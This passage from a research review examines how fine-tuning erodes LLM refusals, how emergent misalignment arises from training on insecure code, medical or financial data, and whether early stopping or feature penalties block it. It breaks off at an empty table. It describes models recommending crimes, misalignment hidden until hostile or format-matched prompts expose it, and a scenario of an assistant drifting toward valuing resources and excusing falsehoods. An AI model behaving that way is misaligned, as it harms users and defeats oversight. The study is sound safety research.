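Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on the questions from Dolly and Alpaca, once with the original answers and once with answers the model had written itself, keeping the settings and the number of examples the same. The model was far less harmful after training on its own answers than after training on the original ones. With its own answers to the Dolly questions, it became safer after one epoch, then slipped slightly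 below its starting level of safety. This fits the earlier finding that on-policy data changes a model less.

The paper describes its two open models as instruction-tuned but links to the versions without instruction tuning. If the experiments used those versions, the models had few trained refusals to lose, and the results would be weaker evidence about chat models.

Individual examples within a dataset can also differ greatly. Guan and colleagues searched Alpaca and Dolly for outliers, harmless examples that produce unusually large gradients, adjusted for answer length. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 of these outliers and had GPT-4 rate its answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 1.18.

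| Training data | Chosen from Alpaca | Chosen from Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Full dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 outliers | 3.47 | 3.71 |

The outliers did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful examples, which gave a score of 3.55. They did far more damage than the full dataset that contained them, so the rest of the data must dilute or counteract their effect.

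Settings still affected the harm from the outliers, which rose with the learning rate up to about 5 × 10⁻⁵ and then leveled off, and was highest at batch sizes of 10 to 20. Guan and colleagues suggest a lower learning rate as a simple defense. The direction of the outliers' gradients probably matters more than their size, because large gradients could act like a higher learning rate, but Adam removes much of that effect.

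Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data isn't selected for outliers. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that random examples weakened refusals about as much as examples chosen for high or low conflict with safety training. Attack success reached as much as 85.7 percent after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, whereas 100 random examples had almost no effect in the earlier study. The starting models may explain the difference, because much of the 2026 analysis used a model that had apparently learned to refuse from 10,000 examples, and its refusals may have been easier to remove than Llama 2's. LoRA protected the models at first, but less so as the amount of fine-tuning data grew.

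The 2023 results may also overstate the risk of fine-tuning newer models on Alpaca. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three newer Llama and Qwen models on a cleaned version of Alpaca for 300 steps. The models' harm scores on one set of requests stayed between 1.00 and 1.13 on a scale from 1 to 5. Training for the same number of steps on harmless data that taught the models to answer innocent requests they tended to refuse raised the scores to between 2.08 and 2.82. A number of steps that is safe with one harmless dataset may therefore be unsafe with another.

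Fine-tuning can weaken refusals in newer models too. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary LoRA training on grade-school math problems substantially weakened refusals in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B was one of the models that training on Alpaca had left almost unchanged.

### Repeated runs and conflicting findings on epochs

Fraser and colleagues also tested how much results vary when only minor details, such as the random seed, change. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Dolly and on an equal-sized subset of Alpaca, using LoRA, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64. They repeated each run with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs. They gave the models 440 unsafe requests and counted how many each fulfilled.

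In the most extreme case, Llama fine-tuned for four epochs on Dolly fulfilled 73 percent of the requests with one seed and 82 percent with another. Results also varied across repeated tests of the same model, because language models usually generate text partly at random.

Changing only the seed produced a 9-point difference, close to the 11-point improvement that Kim and colleagues found with better settings. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differ, and chance is unlikely to explain similar improvements in three models. But the 2-point gap between the best settings and weight averaging could easily be noise. Choosing the best of many runs by its score on the test requests would also favor lucky runs.

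Studies also disagree about whether longer training increases harm. The 2023 study found slightly less harm after five epochs than after one. Fraser and colleagues cite work by Lyu and colleagues (2024) in which harm generally rose with more epochs. In Fraser and colleagues' own runs, harm either rose or stayed high. In the Dolly runs described above, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, harm fell with more epochs.

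Studies are hard to compare partly because they measure training in epochs, and the number of steps in an epoch varies. One epoch was about 390 steps in the 2023 Alpaca runs, 229 in the runs with five seeds and 900 in the ordinary Dolly run. The same problem arises within a single study when a model is trained for one epoch on each of two datasets of different sizes, because both the data and the number of steps change. Safety results would be much easier to compare if researchers reported step counts, learning rate schedules and results from several seeds.

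### Settings for safety training itself

Too little refusal training leaves a model unsafe, while too much can make it refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, looked for training settings that balanced safety against needless refusals. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 8B that could follow instructions but had no safety training, using 1,200 harmful requests with safe responses, many of which began with phrases such as "I'm sorry". They tried 108 combinations of six learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, one to three epochs, and six batch sizes from 8 to 256. They measured unsafe answers on two benchmarks and needless refusals on 250 harmless prompts.

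They combined the two using the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where R is the share of harmful requests the model handles safely and P is the share of harmless requests it answers. A model with R = 0.95 and P = 0.70 scores 0.81, while one with both at 0.90 scores 0.90, so a model that becomes safe by refusing too much gets a lower score.

The best combination was a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a batch size of 8 and two epochs, or 300 steps. These settings could move each weight by at most 0.0003, compared with up to 0.0225 for the most aggressive combination. Teaching this model to refuse evidently took very little weight movement, as the earlier evidence on shallow safety training suggests. Joshi and colleagues reduced forgetting with similar settings, taking many small steps at a low learning rate.

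The search is weak evidence for these exact settings. The researchers scored needless refusals for only 60 combinations, none with a learning rate above 10⁻⁵, and they detected refusals by matching phrases. Most of the 60 gave good results, so the best combination's advantage may be small. It had the lowest learning rate and the smallest batch size in the search, so a better combination could lie outside the range. A high F1 score doesn't guarantee that the refusals would survive later fine-tuning, and a model that has changed so little may lose them easily.

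The choice of data had a much clearer effect. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained the same model at fixed settings on three sets of 2,400 examples. The table's "borderline" requests sound dangerous but are harmless.

| Training data | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | 97.9% | 43.5% | 60.3 |
| Borderline requests only | 72.6% | 81.9% | 77.0 |
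| Half of each | 95.6% | 72.3% | 82.3 |

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model only on adversarial requests raised its refusals of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks from about 20 percent to between 74 and 84 percent. A control run raised them by only 8 to 10 percentage points, so the adversarial data caused most of the increase, not LoRA fine-tuning in general.

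## Whether broad misalignment appears only after the narrow task is learned

The harmless datasets in the last section made chat models more willing to carry out dangerous requests. Training on a narrow, flawed task can also make a model volunteer harmful answers to innocent questions about other subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. They named the effect emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't have been the cause.

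If a model learns the narrow task before it becomes broadly misaligned, a developer can stop training in between and keep the skill without the misalignment. If the two develop together, stopping earlier reduces the misalignment but also leaves the model worse at the task.

### Insecure code, checkpoint by checkpoint

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for a gap between when a model learns the narrow task and when it becomes broadly misaligned. They used GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families, with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model with LoRA on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, and repeated almost all of these runs with a second random seed. They used 5,400 examples in batches of 128, so one epoch took 43 steps, and saved a checkpoint every few steps.

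They tested the models with 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 finished this one with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described confronting the person with a gun after training on insecure code. Each model completed each sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. The researchers subtracted the insecure-code model's average score from the secure-code model's, and counted the insecure-code model as misaligned only if the gap was statistically significant.

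The secure-code comparison is useful because odd but harmless training data can also produce some misaligned answers. After Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9 percent of its coherent answers were misaligned.

Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (gaps of 3.06 and 4.42 points) and Qwen3-235B (1.02 and 1.21) became misaligned with both seeds. Three more did so with one seed, making seven affected runs in all. For each of these runs, Schreiber and Goldstein found the latest checkpoint without a significant gap and measured how much of the skill of writing insecure code the model had acquired by then.

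| Model | Last passing step of 40 (share of task learned), seed 100 | The same, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | step 8 (93.3%) | step 8 (100%) |
| Qwen3-235B | step 24 (96.6%) | step 12 (75.1%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no significant gap | step 28 (87.2%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | no significant gap | step 32 (100%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | no significant gap | step 36 (98.5%) |

In five of the seven runs, a developer could have kept at least 90 percent of the skill with no significant misalignment. The misalignment came late relative to the skill, but not always late in the run. DeepSeek-V3.1 last passed at step 8, after only 1,024 examples. Each run went through its data once, so the "overtraining" in the paper's title refers to further training on new examples of something the model could mostly do already.

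Larger models had larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment across the 13 models. The correlation depends heavily on the few models above 200 billion weights. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models with 4 to 70 billion weights on 13 datasets and saw no clear relationship with size. The most affected was a Ministral model with 14 billion weights. Their result is compatible with a threshold near 200 billion weights for insecure code, but below that, size is a poor predictor of misalignment.

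### A lower learning rate for GPT-4o

OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the final model, so Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't choose a checkpoint for GPT-4o. They cut the learning rate to 0.03 times the default instead. The model kept 97.7 percent of its performance on the task, while the alignment gap fell 76.5 percent, from 2.38 points to 0.56.

If the service uses an optimizer like Adam and took the same number of steps, the lower rate cut the maximum distance the weights could move by 97 percent. The default rate was evidently far higher than the task required. But lowering the rate without adding steps also acts like shortening the run. Training at the low rate for about 33 times as many steps would show whether the lower rate prevented the misalignment or only delayed it, but the study included no such run.

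The size of the reduction is also uncertain. In the paper's main GPT-4o replication, the two models scored 77.0 and 90.4 percent on the same benchmark, equivalent to a gap of only 1.34 on a ten-point scale. Measured against that gap, the lower learning rate would have removed about 58 percent of the misalignment.

### Six verdicts on one model

Schreiber and Goldstein trained the open models on reckless medical advice as well as insecure code. They also tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The next table combines their results for Qwen3-235B. Schreiber and Goldstein give the last passing checkpoint of each affected run, and the table is based on the assumption that the run passed at every earlier point.

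| Training data and test | Step 4 | Step 12 | Step 20 | Step 24 | Step 36 | Step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, alignment, seed 100 | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Insecure code, alignment, seed 200 | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Insecure code, truthfulness, seed 100 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Insecure code, truthfulness, seed 200 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
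| Medical advice, alignment | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Medical advice, truthfulness | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |

A developer who had only the first insecure-code run would probably choose step 24, where the model passes both tests with 96.6 percent of the task learned. With the other seed, the model fails the alignment test at the same step. It last passed at step 12, with about three quarters of the task learned. The data, objective, learning rate and step count were the same in both runs, so a stopping point found in one run is not a safe limit for the next, and the developer has to test the checkpoint that will be released.

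### Where stopping early failed

Training on medical data made all 12 open models misaligned. Eleven of them last passed the alignment test at step 4 or earlier, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had no passing checkpoint. At those last passing checkpoints, an average of 38.6 percent of the eventual drop in training loss had occurred, and at most 72.4 percent. Early stopping therefore never produced a model that had learned 90 percent of the task, as measured by the drop in loss, and still passed the alignment test.

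Schreiber and Goldstein think this is because reckless medical advice is much closer to the benchmark's questions about harm and safety than insecure code is. That seems plausible, though two kinds of training data are too few to establish a rule. They also measured progress by tested skill for code but by training loss for medicine. Loss can keep falling after a model has learned the skill, so the medical models may have been further along than 38.6 percent. Even so, no medical run got past step 4, while every affected code run got at least to step 8.

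The results for truthfulness were more mixed. Thirteen insecure-code runs ended with significantly worse TruthfulQA scores. In 11 of them, a passing checkpoint had learned at least 93 percent of the task. In the other two, the model became less truthful as it learned the task or before. Llama 3.1 70B last passed at step 12, when it had made no measurable progress on the task. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base last passed at step 3, when it had learned 5.9 percent of the task, and its truthfulness then fell at almost the same pace as it learned the rest.

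The same DeepSeek run passed the alignment test until step 36. A developer who monitored only alignment would have stopped 33 steps too late to preserve truthfulness. Across the study, 15 insecure-code runs failed at least one of the two tests by the end of training, but only five failed both.

After medical training, seven models became less truthful. Four of them had a checkpoint that passed on truthfulness after at least 90 percent of the drop in loss. Stopping early could therefore keep some models from becoming generally untruthful, even where it couldn't keep them aligned.

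### What a passing checkpoint can hide

A checkpoint passed if its difference from the secure-code model was not statistically significant, which is a weak standard of safety. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base passed at the end of its first run with a gap of 1.34 points (p = 0.205), while Qwen3-235B failed with smaller gaps of 1.02 and 1.21. The DeepSeek-V3.1-Base result implies a 95 percent confidence interval of very roughly −0.7 to 3.4, so the true gap could have been zero or as large as the one in DeepSeek-V3.1's first run. Searching backward for the latest passing checkpoint also favors checkpoints that passed by luck.

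A stricter test would set a maximum acceptable gap in advance, say 0.5 points, and pass a checkpoint only if the whole interval was below it. The DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run would fail this test, or at least need more data.

The choice of judge also adds uncertainty. When Schreiber and Goldstein had a second model score 100 completions, its scores differed from the first judge's by 2.27 points on average. Some of that difference averages out over hundreds of completions, but any systematic part would not. Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers with different judges and different rules for borderline scores, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. A change of that size could easily move the last passing step.

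The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the questions asked. Domingues and colleagues found that training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most studies use, but made the models noticeably more discriminatory. Betley and colleagues' original model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on those eight questions, which they had selected, and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

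Schreiber and Goldstein also tried to bring the misalignment back with system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Some prompts told the model to be evil or malicious, and others mentioned secure or insecure code. Answers scoring 3 or below counted as misaligned. Early stopping had mostly hidden the problem in Qwen3-235B. Under the malicious, evil and insecure-code prompts, the early-stopped model gave misaligned answers 43 to 48 percent of the time, compared with 52 to 53 percent for the fully trained model and 21 to 27 percent for the secure-code model.

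The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did better. Under the "evil" prompt it gave misaligned answers 45 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the secure-code model and 74 percent for the fully trained one. Under the code-related prompts it was less misaligned than the secure-code model. But the secure-code model was a poor safety baseline, since it gave misaligned answers 22 percent of the time with no special prompt. The paper's discussion describes early-stopped models in general as comparable to secure-code models under such prompts, but this is true of DeepSeek and not of Qwen.

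Prompts that resemble the training data can expose hidden misalignment, as hostile instructions can. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20 percent insecure code, the model seemed almost perfectly aligned on the usual questions, but 22.3 percent of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked it to format them as a Python string, as in the coding data. Coding cues could also bring out misalignment after further training on 10,000 harmless examples. The study did not cover early stopping, but an obvious test for any checkpoint that looks safe would be to ask it ordinary questions in the format of the training data.

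### Different schedules at the same loss

A gentler learning rate schedule might in principle let a model learn the narrow task without the broad misalignment. To look for such a schedule, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA on risky financial advice for about 300 steps. In some runs, the learning rate fell along a cosine curve, with or without restarts, after 5, 30 or 80 warmup steps. In others, it rose and fell in cycles. The learning rates tested were 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵.

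They then searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. A large difference in score would suggest that some schedule had found a better solution. On 24 questions about harm, the largest difference was 14.4 points out of 100, which looks promising. With more questions it shrank:

| Number of questions | Largest advantage at lower loss | Correlation between loss and alignment |
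|---|---|---|
| 24 | 14.4 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 9.1 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 0.68 |
| 320 | 1.5 | 0.84 |

The apparent advantage was almost entirely noise. With 320 questions, training loss predicted alignment well, and no schedule did much better than expected from its loss. The table also shows the risk of choosing checkpoints with a small test, which will usually make some checkpoint look better than it is.

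This may be compatible with the insecure-code results, although the two seem to conflict. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned to write insecure code well before they became misaligned, but they measured that skill, while Zhang and colleagues measured training loss. Misalignment could follow the loss closely and still appear after the skill.

The data may explain more of the difference. The risky financial advice resembles the medical data more than the code because both give users harmful advice, and the medical runs also became misaligned early. The financial runs were badly misaligned by the end, with an average alignment score of 18 out of 100 on the harm questions. Comparing such models would not reveal a safe period near the start of training.

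The two studies disagree about a suggestion rather than a result. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that a lower learning rate may let a model find a narrower solution when the task and untruthfulness are hard to separate. The financial runs show no sign of this, but their learning rates differed only by a factor of three. The GPT-4o rates differed by a factor of 33, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the low-rate run reached the same training loss. Rofin and colleagues found that higher rates caused more forgetting at equal loss, so testing a wider range of rates could still reveal an effect.

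Restrained training, which keeps a model close to its starting weights, may favor broad misalignment over narrow misalignment. Soligo and colleagues found that a model needs smaller weight changes to become generally misaligned than to become misaligned in only one domain, according to *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025). That possibility fits the medical and financial results better than the insecure-code results, in which models learned most of the skill without measurable misalignment.

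### A steady change that looks like a late one

Misalignment can appear late in test results even if it has been developing since the first step. A steady rise in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), increases the probability p only slowly at first when p is small. Suppose training raises the log-odds of writing insecure code and the log-odds of a misaligned answer by 6 each, in equal steps. The first starts at −2 and the second at −8. The last column adds a hostile prompt that raises the log-odds of a misaligned answer by 4.

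| Share of run completed | Writes insecure code | Share of task learned | Misaligned answers | Misaligned answers, hostile prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 0% | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| One third | 50% | 44% | 0.2% | 12% |
| Two thirds | 88% | 88% | 1.8% | 50% |
| All | 98% | 100% | 12% | 88% |

A test with 720 completions would be expected to find about 2 misaligned ones after a third of the run, 13 after two thirds and 86 at the end. A tester would conclude that the model had learned the task first and become misaligned afterward, although both changes proceeded at the same speed. Stopping at two thirds would still make misaligned answers much rarer than at the end, but the hostile prompt would produce them half the time, similar to its effect on the early-stopped Qwen3-235B. This explanation fits DeepSeek-V3.1 less well.

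*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) measured this kind of early movement in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For unrelated questions, Nadaf compared the log-probability of a misaligned answer with that of an aligned one, and calculated how the first Adam step would change the difference. A step on insecure code shifted the difference toward the misaligned answers by about 7 percent more than a step on the same code framed as educational. The first step also predicted which questions would shift most over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80.

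The contrast began at step one, but the model's judged answers still didn't show it at step 375. At that step, 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the answers were misaligned in the insecure-code runs and 4.5 to 8.0 percent in the educational runs.

It is less clear that this change was misalignment. A training step on ordinary chat data pointed toward the misaligned answers slightly more than a step on insecure code did, so the measure picks up a lot of movement that any fine-tuning would cause. Nadaf's result makes a sharp boundary between a safe stage and an unsafe one less likely, but it does not give developers a reliable early warning.

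### Blocking misalignment during training

Kaczér and colleagues found that penalizing KL divergence from the starting model prevented broad misalignment. The penalty also kept models from learning the narrow behavior and hindered an arithmetic task that required them to act very differently from before. The insecure-code models whose training stopped early kept more of what they had learned, although the studies used different models and data. Kaczér and colleagues also cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that a little further training without the penalty makes the misalignment broad again.

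Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used a more selective penalty in *BLOCK-EM*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice, then used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features in one middle layer. They chose features that made the original model misaligned when strengthened or weakened, and that repaired the misaligned fine-tuned model when changed in the opposite direction.

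They then trained the original model again with a penalty on those features alone. For a feature that promotes misalignment, the penalty is λ times the square of any increase over the starting model's value. If the starting value is 2.0 and training raises it to 2.5, the penalty is 0.25λ. If training lowers it to 1.5, there is no penalty. For features that suppress misalignment, the penalty applies to decreases instead.

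After one epoch of ordinary training on a narrow task of giving bad advice, 40 percent of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. A penalty strength of 1,000 reduced this to 21 percent, and a strength of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8 percent, though 12 percent of answers were then incoherent. Across six kinds of training data, a strength of 13,000 largely separated broad misalignment from the narrow task, cutting misalignment by 93 percent on average and performance on the task by only about 4 percent.

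The reduction in misalignment didn't last through longer training. With a penalty strength of 3,000, misalignment was back to about 32 percent after two epochs, and it gradually returned under stronger penalties too. The longer runs used a constant learning rate of 3.75 × 10⁻⁵ instead of one that fell steadily from 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ to zero. Both schedules have the same total learning rate over one epoch, so the second epoch doubled the limit on how far the weights could move. A developer who tested only the one-epoch model would have had good evidence that the method worked and no warning that another epoch would undo most of its effect.

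Ustaomeroglu and Qu investigated how the misalignment came back. It returned even when they froze all the layers after the blocked one, so it didn't depend on changes to those layers. When they replaced the blocked layer's activity with the original model's at each generated token, the misaligned answers disappeared. Other features in or before that layer had apparently taken over the blocked features' role. The researchers searched again, found 20 features that could still steer the model toward misalignment, and added them to the blocked set. Misalignment then stayed consistently lower in the longer runs.

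## Whether long reinforcement learning still leaves a model shaped by pretraining

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model learned in pretraining to write as many kinds of people, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning on insecure code makes it more likely to write as a malicious one. Some researchers similarly predict how ordinary assistants will behave from what their models learned in pretraining. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gave an early version of this argument, describing a fine-tuned model as still a model of human text, "albeit one that has been slightly skewed". This description is more plausible when the later training is short than when reinforcement learning uses as much computation as pretraining did.

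### Training from feedback as conditioning

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues treat a pretrained model as a predictor of the text people would collect from the world. A prompt conditions the predictor. Given the opening of a news article, for example, the model predicts how the article would continue if someone had really published that opening. Reinforcement learning could impose a less direct condition, such as "raters find this answer helpful". The RLHF conditioning hypothesis is that a model trained this way is still a predictor, with that condition built in.

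The alternative is that training has produced an agent that pursues reward and may deceive people to get it. A developer can make a predictor safer by choosing a safer condition, but there is no reason to expect that to work on an agent. Hubinger and colleagues call the hypothesis that the model is still a predictor "plausible, but uncertain". Even if it is true, the developer may not know which condition the model has learned, because "this is a helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" can earn the same reward.

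The hypothesis allows the model to move far from its starting point. If acceptable answers earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, then as the KL penalty shrinks toward zero, the penalized optimum approaches the starting model with its unacceptable answers removed and the rest kept in the same proportions. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, this moved the model only a short way, because half its answers were already correct. If only one answer in a million had been acceptable, the model would have moved very far, to a KL divergence of 13.8, and would still be a conditioned predictor.

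Real training often fails to keep those proportions. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) distinguishes the mathematical result, which describes the optimum, from the stronger claim that models trained in practice are conditioned predictors. Hubinger and colleagues note that trained models often settle on one kind of high-reward answer and drop equally good ones, which exact conditioning would keep.

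They suggest keeping the hypothesis true in practice by adding a KL penalty or mixing pretraining data into the later training. They also count stopping at a KL threshold as an implicit penalty, and suspect that it matters little whether the penalty is explicit or implicit. That support for the hypothesis is weaker now than in 2023, because much reasoning training drops the explicit penalty, and Ackermann and colleagues found that early stopping alone did less than early stopping with a penalty.

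Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways the hypothesis could fail. If the outcome of training depends heavily on where it starts, reinforcement learning might repurpose the machinery the model uses to predict goal-directed people, so that it chooses the model's own actions. Regularization could help because it forces the model to remain a good general predictor. If training instead tends toward the simplest solution whatever the starting point, an agent with a simple goal might be easier to encode than a complicated condition. Limiting the number of steps would then only delay the failure.

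In supervised fine-tuning, whether a model remains a predictor depends more on the kind of data than on the amount. Ordinary documents written by people amount to more pretraining data, so even a long run on them should leave a predictor. Text that the model wrote itself, selected for high reward, is less like pretraining data and therefore more of a concern. But training on such on-policy data also tends to keep a model closest to its starting point, so the training that changes a model least may not be the most likely to leave it a predictor.

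### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. In their account, later training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, whose traits then largely explain how the AI assistant behaves. They do not claim the idea as their own, and they are unsure how complete an explanation it is.

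One account holds that how a model generalizes from a training example depends on what sort of character would give that answer. Someone who slips security holes into code unasked is more likely to be malicious than someone who does so on request, who may just be following instructions. This fits the finding that training on insecure code causes much less broad misalignment when the prompts ask for it. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, and it began to answer as if it were the nineteenth century, stating for example that the United States has 38 states.

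Models' internal activity also provides evidence of pretraining's influence. In GPT-4o, one internal feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. In other models, researchers found a direction in the internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The pretrained versions already had this direction, and in them it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

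A stricter version of the theory treats every training example as evidence about who is writing. Suppose 2 percent of the authors a model can imitate are malicious, and malicious authors write a certain kind of insecure answer 2.5 times as often as others. If each example is independent evidence, the probability that the author is malicious rises to 4.9 percent after one such answer, 67 percent after five and 99.5 percent after ten. In this version, more training selects an existing character more strongly rather than creating a new one.

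Critics object that such numbers are easy to choose after seeing the results. Many well-meaning programmers write insecure code, and if they did so as often as malicious ones, the same theory would have predicted no emergent misalignment. This objection is weaker for the bird names, since archaic names are plainly more common in old texts, but predictions written down before an experiment would be much better evidence than explanations of known results.

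Marks and colleagues also report results that count against the strict version. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide its next task: calculating a dice probability if heads, or writing a program to help poison a city's water supply if tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variants, it generally favored the task that Claude prefers, although a pure text predictor's odds for a coin flip should not depend on the Assistant's preferences. The pretrained version usually gave each outcome about even odds.

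They give two reasons why the Assistant might nevertheless explain most of an assistant's behavior, and these depend on different limits:

- **Little new learning.** Later training may mostly bring out abilities the model already had. This requires the training to be limited in amount, and Marks and colleagues expect the argument to weaken as developers scale it up.
- **Reuse of existing characters.** A model that can already simulate goal-directed people can fit the new training data most easily by adapting one of them. This requires the training to be limited in kind. It should hold for conversations and tasks that a person could plausibly handle, even in a long run, but might fail for something like running hundreds of factories directly from sensor data.

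Marks and colleagues did not find the model becoming a worse guide to behavior during 2025, when developers substantially scaled up later training. They describe this as an intuitive impression, so it is fairly weak evidence.

### Distance from the start and likeness to a character

How much training has changed a model is weak evidence about whether it still acts like a character. A short run on insecure code was enough to change GPT-4o's apparent character, but a long run on mathematics might change a model's weights and reasoning a great deal and leave its honesty and manners mostly unchanged.

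A model might also seem perfectly human at every moment of a conversation even though no single character explains its overall behavior. Marks and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to keep users engaged, in which a simple mechanism switches between characters until one holds the user's attention. No character has the goal of keeping users engaged, but the system as a whole pursues it.

The model could also keep a single coherent character that gradually stops resembling anyone in the pretraining data. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, expects something like this. In the scenario, early training gives a model the identity of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and long training on agentic tasks then distorts that identity. The model may stop regarding convenient falsehoods as really dishonest. It may also start to value information and resources for their own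 sake, because they were useful in so many tasks. Kokotajlo sees this as the same Assistant throughout, but thinks the word "Assistant" becomes increasingly misleading.

### How much reinforcement learning has grown

OpenAI's charts for its early reasoning models imply that o3 used about ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning as o1. In July 2025, xAI presented a chart for Grok 4 that showed about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Companies rarely publish such figures, and newer models may have used much more reinforcement learning.

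The rapid early growth of reinforcement learning is a poor guide to what will happen next, because it added little to total computation. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent as much computation as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9 percent. Once the two use equal amounts, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large.

Two training stages that use equal computation may not influence the model equally. A model may generate 10,000 tokens of reasoning to receive a single right-or-wrong reward, whereas 10,000 tokens of pretraining text supply a correct next token at almost every position. A short stage can still have a large effect, as Shiromani's measurements of DPO showed. The growth in computation makes it less safe to assume that later training only slightly adjusts the model, but it does not show that pretraining no longer matters.

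### Abilities that no character in the data had

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model as roughly true but argues that it will fail for superintelligent AI. Pretraining data contain no text by a real superintelligence, so if a developer uses reinforcement learning to make Claude superintelligent, the model must extrapolate how such a Claude would behave. Because people learn differently from models, they would extrapolate their own values differently and might not want the result.

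According to the post, a model's original character could still influence which options the model thinks of and which it chooses. If a baby is in the way of a robot making coffee, a friendly character might never think of kicking the baby aside, or might think of it and reject it. But reinforcement learning improves both how the model generates options and how it chooses among them, and the original character may have no settled opinion about a sufficiently unfamiliar decision. The new reasoning might also depend less and less on what the model learned from human text. If the best-rewarded solutions are ones that no person would have written, training will strengthen whatever produced them, and the parts of the model that imitate people may have contributed little.

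One reply to the post is that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no examples to copy either, so the problem isn't unique to language models. Another is that developers strengthen certain motivations throughout training, and these will probably persist as the model's abilities grow, so it won't suddenly have to guess how a superintelligence behaves. A third is that developers may only need trustworthy AIs that can do research at a roughly human level, which could then work on the harder problem.

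Assistants already have some abilities that no person in the data had, such as exact knowledge of the formats for calling software tools, and they have not obviously become less human in other ways. But learning a format is a much smaller extrapolation than the one the post describes. The objection seems strong against relying on a human-like character indefinitely, but weaker against using the idea to predict current models, which is mostly what its proponents do.

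### Safety after training on verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on tasks with checkable answers, is a useful test because the reward does not measure the assistant's character. Cho, Song and colleagues, in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, gave 1,418 unsafe requests to Qwen models before and after training, and an automatic judge decided whether each answer was harmful. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning.

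The starting models differ in an important way that the averages don't show. The table combines the five sets of requests, weighting each by its size, and also lists accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition math problems.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
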